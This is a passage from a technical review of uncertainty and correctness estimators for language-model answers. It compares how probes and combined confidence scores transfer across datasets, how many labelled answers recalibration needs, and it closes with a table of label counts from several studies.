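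Changing the dataset also left the ranking intact but made the calibration much worse. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, reduced ECE from 0.105 to 0.031, close to the dedicated estimator's 0.023. AUROC did not change. The share of answers that the estimator classified correctly rose from 82.8% to 84.4%, because the curve moved the confidence for some answers across the 50% threshold.

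Judged by AUROC, the estimator transfers unusually well compared with most probes. MMLU and TriviaQA both mainly test factual knowledge, a language model graded the answers to both, and the estimator processes the answer with a complete language model instead of a few thousand fixed weights. Its untrained version, P(True), already had an AUROC of 0.839 on TriviaQA. The transfer result comes from one pair of datasets and doesn't show that 700 labels would be enough after a change of task.

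Repairing calibration takes few labels because it only requires estimating a single curve that maps confidence to accuracy. Suppose an estimator's average confidence on new data is 0.90 but only 80% of the answers are right. With 100 labelled answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 10-point gap. With 700, the standard error is 1.5 points overall, or about 5 points in each of ten confidence bins. But applying an increasing curve doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't improve a bad ranking.

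A backwards ranking is an exception, because the developer can fix it by reversing the score. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, when trained on legal data, had an AUROC of about 0.3 on HaluBench, and reversing the score raises that to about 0.7. Labels for 50 right and 50 wrong answers are enough to detect the problem, since a useless score would have an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.06. Reversing a ranking that is close to random doesn't help, so the developer has to refit the weights.

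Refitting a probe takes more labels, and starting from the old weights may help little. Even with 500 target labels, Lee, Seo and Lim's adapted probes performed far worse than probes trained on the target dataset. Srey and colleagues found that a few hundred labels are enough for a new linear probe to reach most of its full performance. A developer with that many target labels should at least compare the adapted probe with one trained from scratch, since starting from the old weights may make the probe worse.

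Labelled answers can also serve as examples in the prompt. For each answer, *Generalized Correctness Models* retrieved the five most similar graded answers by the same model and showed them to the judge. When Qwen3-32B judged Gemma3-27B's answers to MMLU questions, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, AUROC fell slightly. The method needs no training, but it drew its examples from the same 10,000 or so labelled answers that a dedicated estimator would use.

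A small sample of target labels can also be used to check a score, but it reveals only large failures. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.045 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and 0.014 with 500 of each. With 100 labels, we can detect that a probe's AUROC has dropped to 0.60, but not whether it is 0.03 better or worse than MSP's, and many of the differences in this literature are about that small.

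### Fewer weights to fit

Another way to need fewer labels is to choose the estimator from a smaller class of classifiers. Removing classifiers from a class can never increase the divergence, since it leaves fewer pairs that could disagree. But the remaining classifiers may fit both datasets worse, which would raise the source error and λ.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained small classifiers whose only inputs were training-free scores. For short answers they used 17 scores, including six measures of token probability, several measures of agreement among ten further samples, P(True) and a confidence stated in words. A logistic regression on 17 scores has 18 parameters to fit, so 100 labels provide more than five per parameter. A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions has so many weights that even ProbeDrift's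 1,800 labels provide fewer than one for every two.

One study tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and claims in long texts. With 70% of each dataset used for training, the best combination of uncertainty scores ranked answers better than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. For short answers, the average gain was about 0.03 AUROC. Gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. A weighted average of the scores often levelled off at 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression usually at 200 to 300, while methods based on decision trees needed 300 to 500.

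The combinations were also well calibrated in distribution, where the best one in each setting had an ECE of at most 0.06. Label quality matters more when there are only 100 labels. A language-model judge labelled the short answers, and its labels matched those of two human annotators on 96% and 99% of a sample of 400.

The transfer tests used pairs of datasets from the same domain, such as HotpotQA and SimpleQA for facts, or texts about rivers and texts about mushrooms. The combination trained on one dataset beat the best single score on the other in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the target dataset, and in 13 cases it was no lower. The researchers did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to facts, where they expect the drop could be substantially larger.

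For these transfer results, Chauhan and colleagues trained on 70% of the source dataset rather than on 100 labels. That was 700 answers for mathematics and facts, about 430 programs for code, and up to about 11,000 claims for long texts. Since logistic regression levels off early when tested in distribution, 200 labels might transfer nearly as well, but that is a guess.

The researchers picked the single score that did best on the test data, which a user could not do, so the real advantage of combining scores may be larger. But they also reported the best of four ways of combining the scores, chosen separately for each comparison, which may make the advantage look larger than it is. Some of the differences are also close to the noise. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on HotpotQA, the best text-only score has an AUROC of 0.828, and the best score overall has 0.818. The overall set includes the text-only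 scores, so this would be impossible if both figures came from the same answers and the same set of scores.

The gains depend on sampling several answers. Combinations of scores that need only the text of the answers beat the best such score in 19 of 20 settings, whereas combinations of the six token-probability measures from a single answer did so in 11 of 20. Those six measures are closely related, so combining them gives a classifier little extra information. A developer therefore needs fewer labels but must generate ten additional samples per question, which a probe does not need.

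However, a developer needs some labels anyway to choose a training-free score, and Chauhan and colleagues point out that the same labels are enough to train a combination of scores. They also report a similar figure from an earlier paper, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, linear combinations of scores for short answers beat the best single method with as few as 100 labelled examples, although a single decision tree was generally not competitive.

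As a compromise, Ha and Vo kept all 4,096 hidden-state features and added a few that they call data-agnostic. For multiple-choice questions, the five added features were the probabilities of the four options, sorted from high to low, and the entropy of those probabilities. For short answers, the four added features were the average and maximum, over the tokens, of the negative log-probability and of the entropy. Across two models and 18 combinations of source and target, the added features raised accuracy in 33 of 36 cases and AUROC in 32, but they also raised ECE in 30.

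Some gains were large. For transfer from SQuAD to TriviaQA with Llama2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.782, close to the 0.796 of a forest trained on TriviaQA's hidden states. But Ha and Vo do not compare this result with one from the added features alone. In Liu, Pan and colleagues' experiments with the same model on TriviaQA, the best training-free score reached 0.773. The improved forest may therefore owe most of its performance to token probabilities, with the hidden states contributing little to the transfer.

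Training may not give the transferable features enough weight, because it weights them only by how useful they are on the source. In a forest trained on MMLU for Mistral-7B, the five new features had the greatest influence on the predictions. In one trained on the common-sense dataset SWAG for Llama2-7B, none of them ranked at the top, and they did not consistently improve transfer to or from SWAG. Ha and Vo also cut the hidden-state features to the 300 that correlated most strongly with the source labels, expecting the new features to help more. In 24 of 36 cases, the gain was largest with 300 features and smallest with five layers of hidden states, as expected.

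### Label counts compared

The table lists the main results in order of how far the test data were from the labelled data. The rows use different measures, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

| Labels | Where the labels came from | Test data | Result | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | the target dataset | same dataset | combined scores start to beat the best single score | Chauhan and colleagues |
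| 128 to 256 | the target dataset | same dataset | linear probes reach most of their full AUROC | Srey and colleagues |
| About 80,000 | eight other models, MMLU | new model, MMLU | AUROC equal to or above that of a dedicated estimator | *Generalized Correctness Models* |
| About 430 to 11,000 | a paired dataset | same domain | combined scores beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases | Chauhan and colleagues |
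| 256 | biographies | other subjects, long texts | AUROC of 0.620 for a hidden-state probe, against 0.682 for token entropy | Srey and colleagues |
| About 1,000 | 16 benchmarks | open-ended MMLU | fine-tuned models beat sampling and zero-shot self-assessment | Kapoor and colleagues |
| About 80,000, plus 700 from the target | MMLU and TriviaQA | TriviaQA | ECE falls from 0.105 to 0.031, with AUROC unchanged | *Generalized Correctness Models* |
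| 7,200 instead of 1,800 | nine other datasets | held-out dataset | PRR rises from 0.36 to 0.40 | Stacey and colleagues |
| 7,200 instead of 1,800 | several datasets, different task | new task | PRR rises from 0.30 to 0.32 | Stacey and colleagues |
| About 7,000 | seven short-answer benchmarks | claims in long texts | AUROC of 0.577 for a hidden-state probe, against 0.682 for token entropy | Srey and colleagues |
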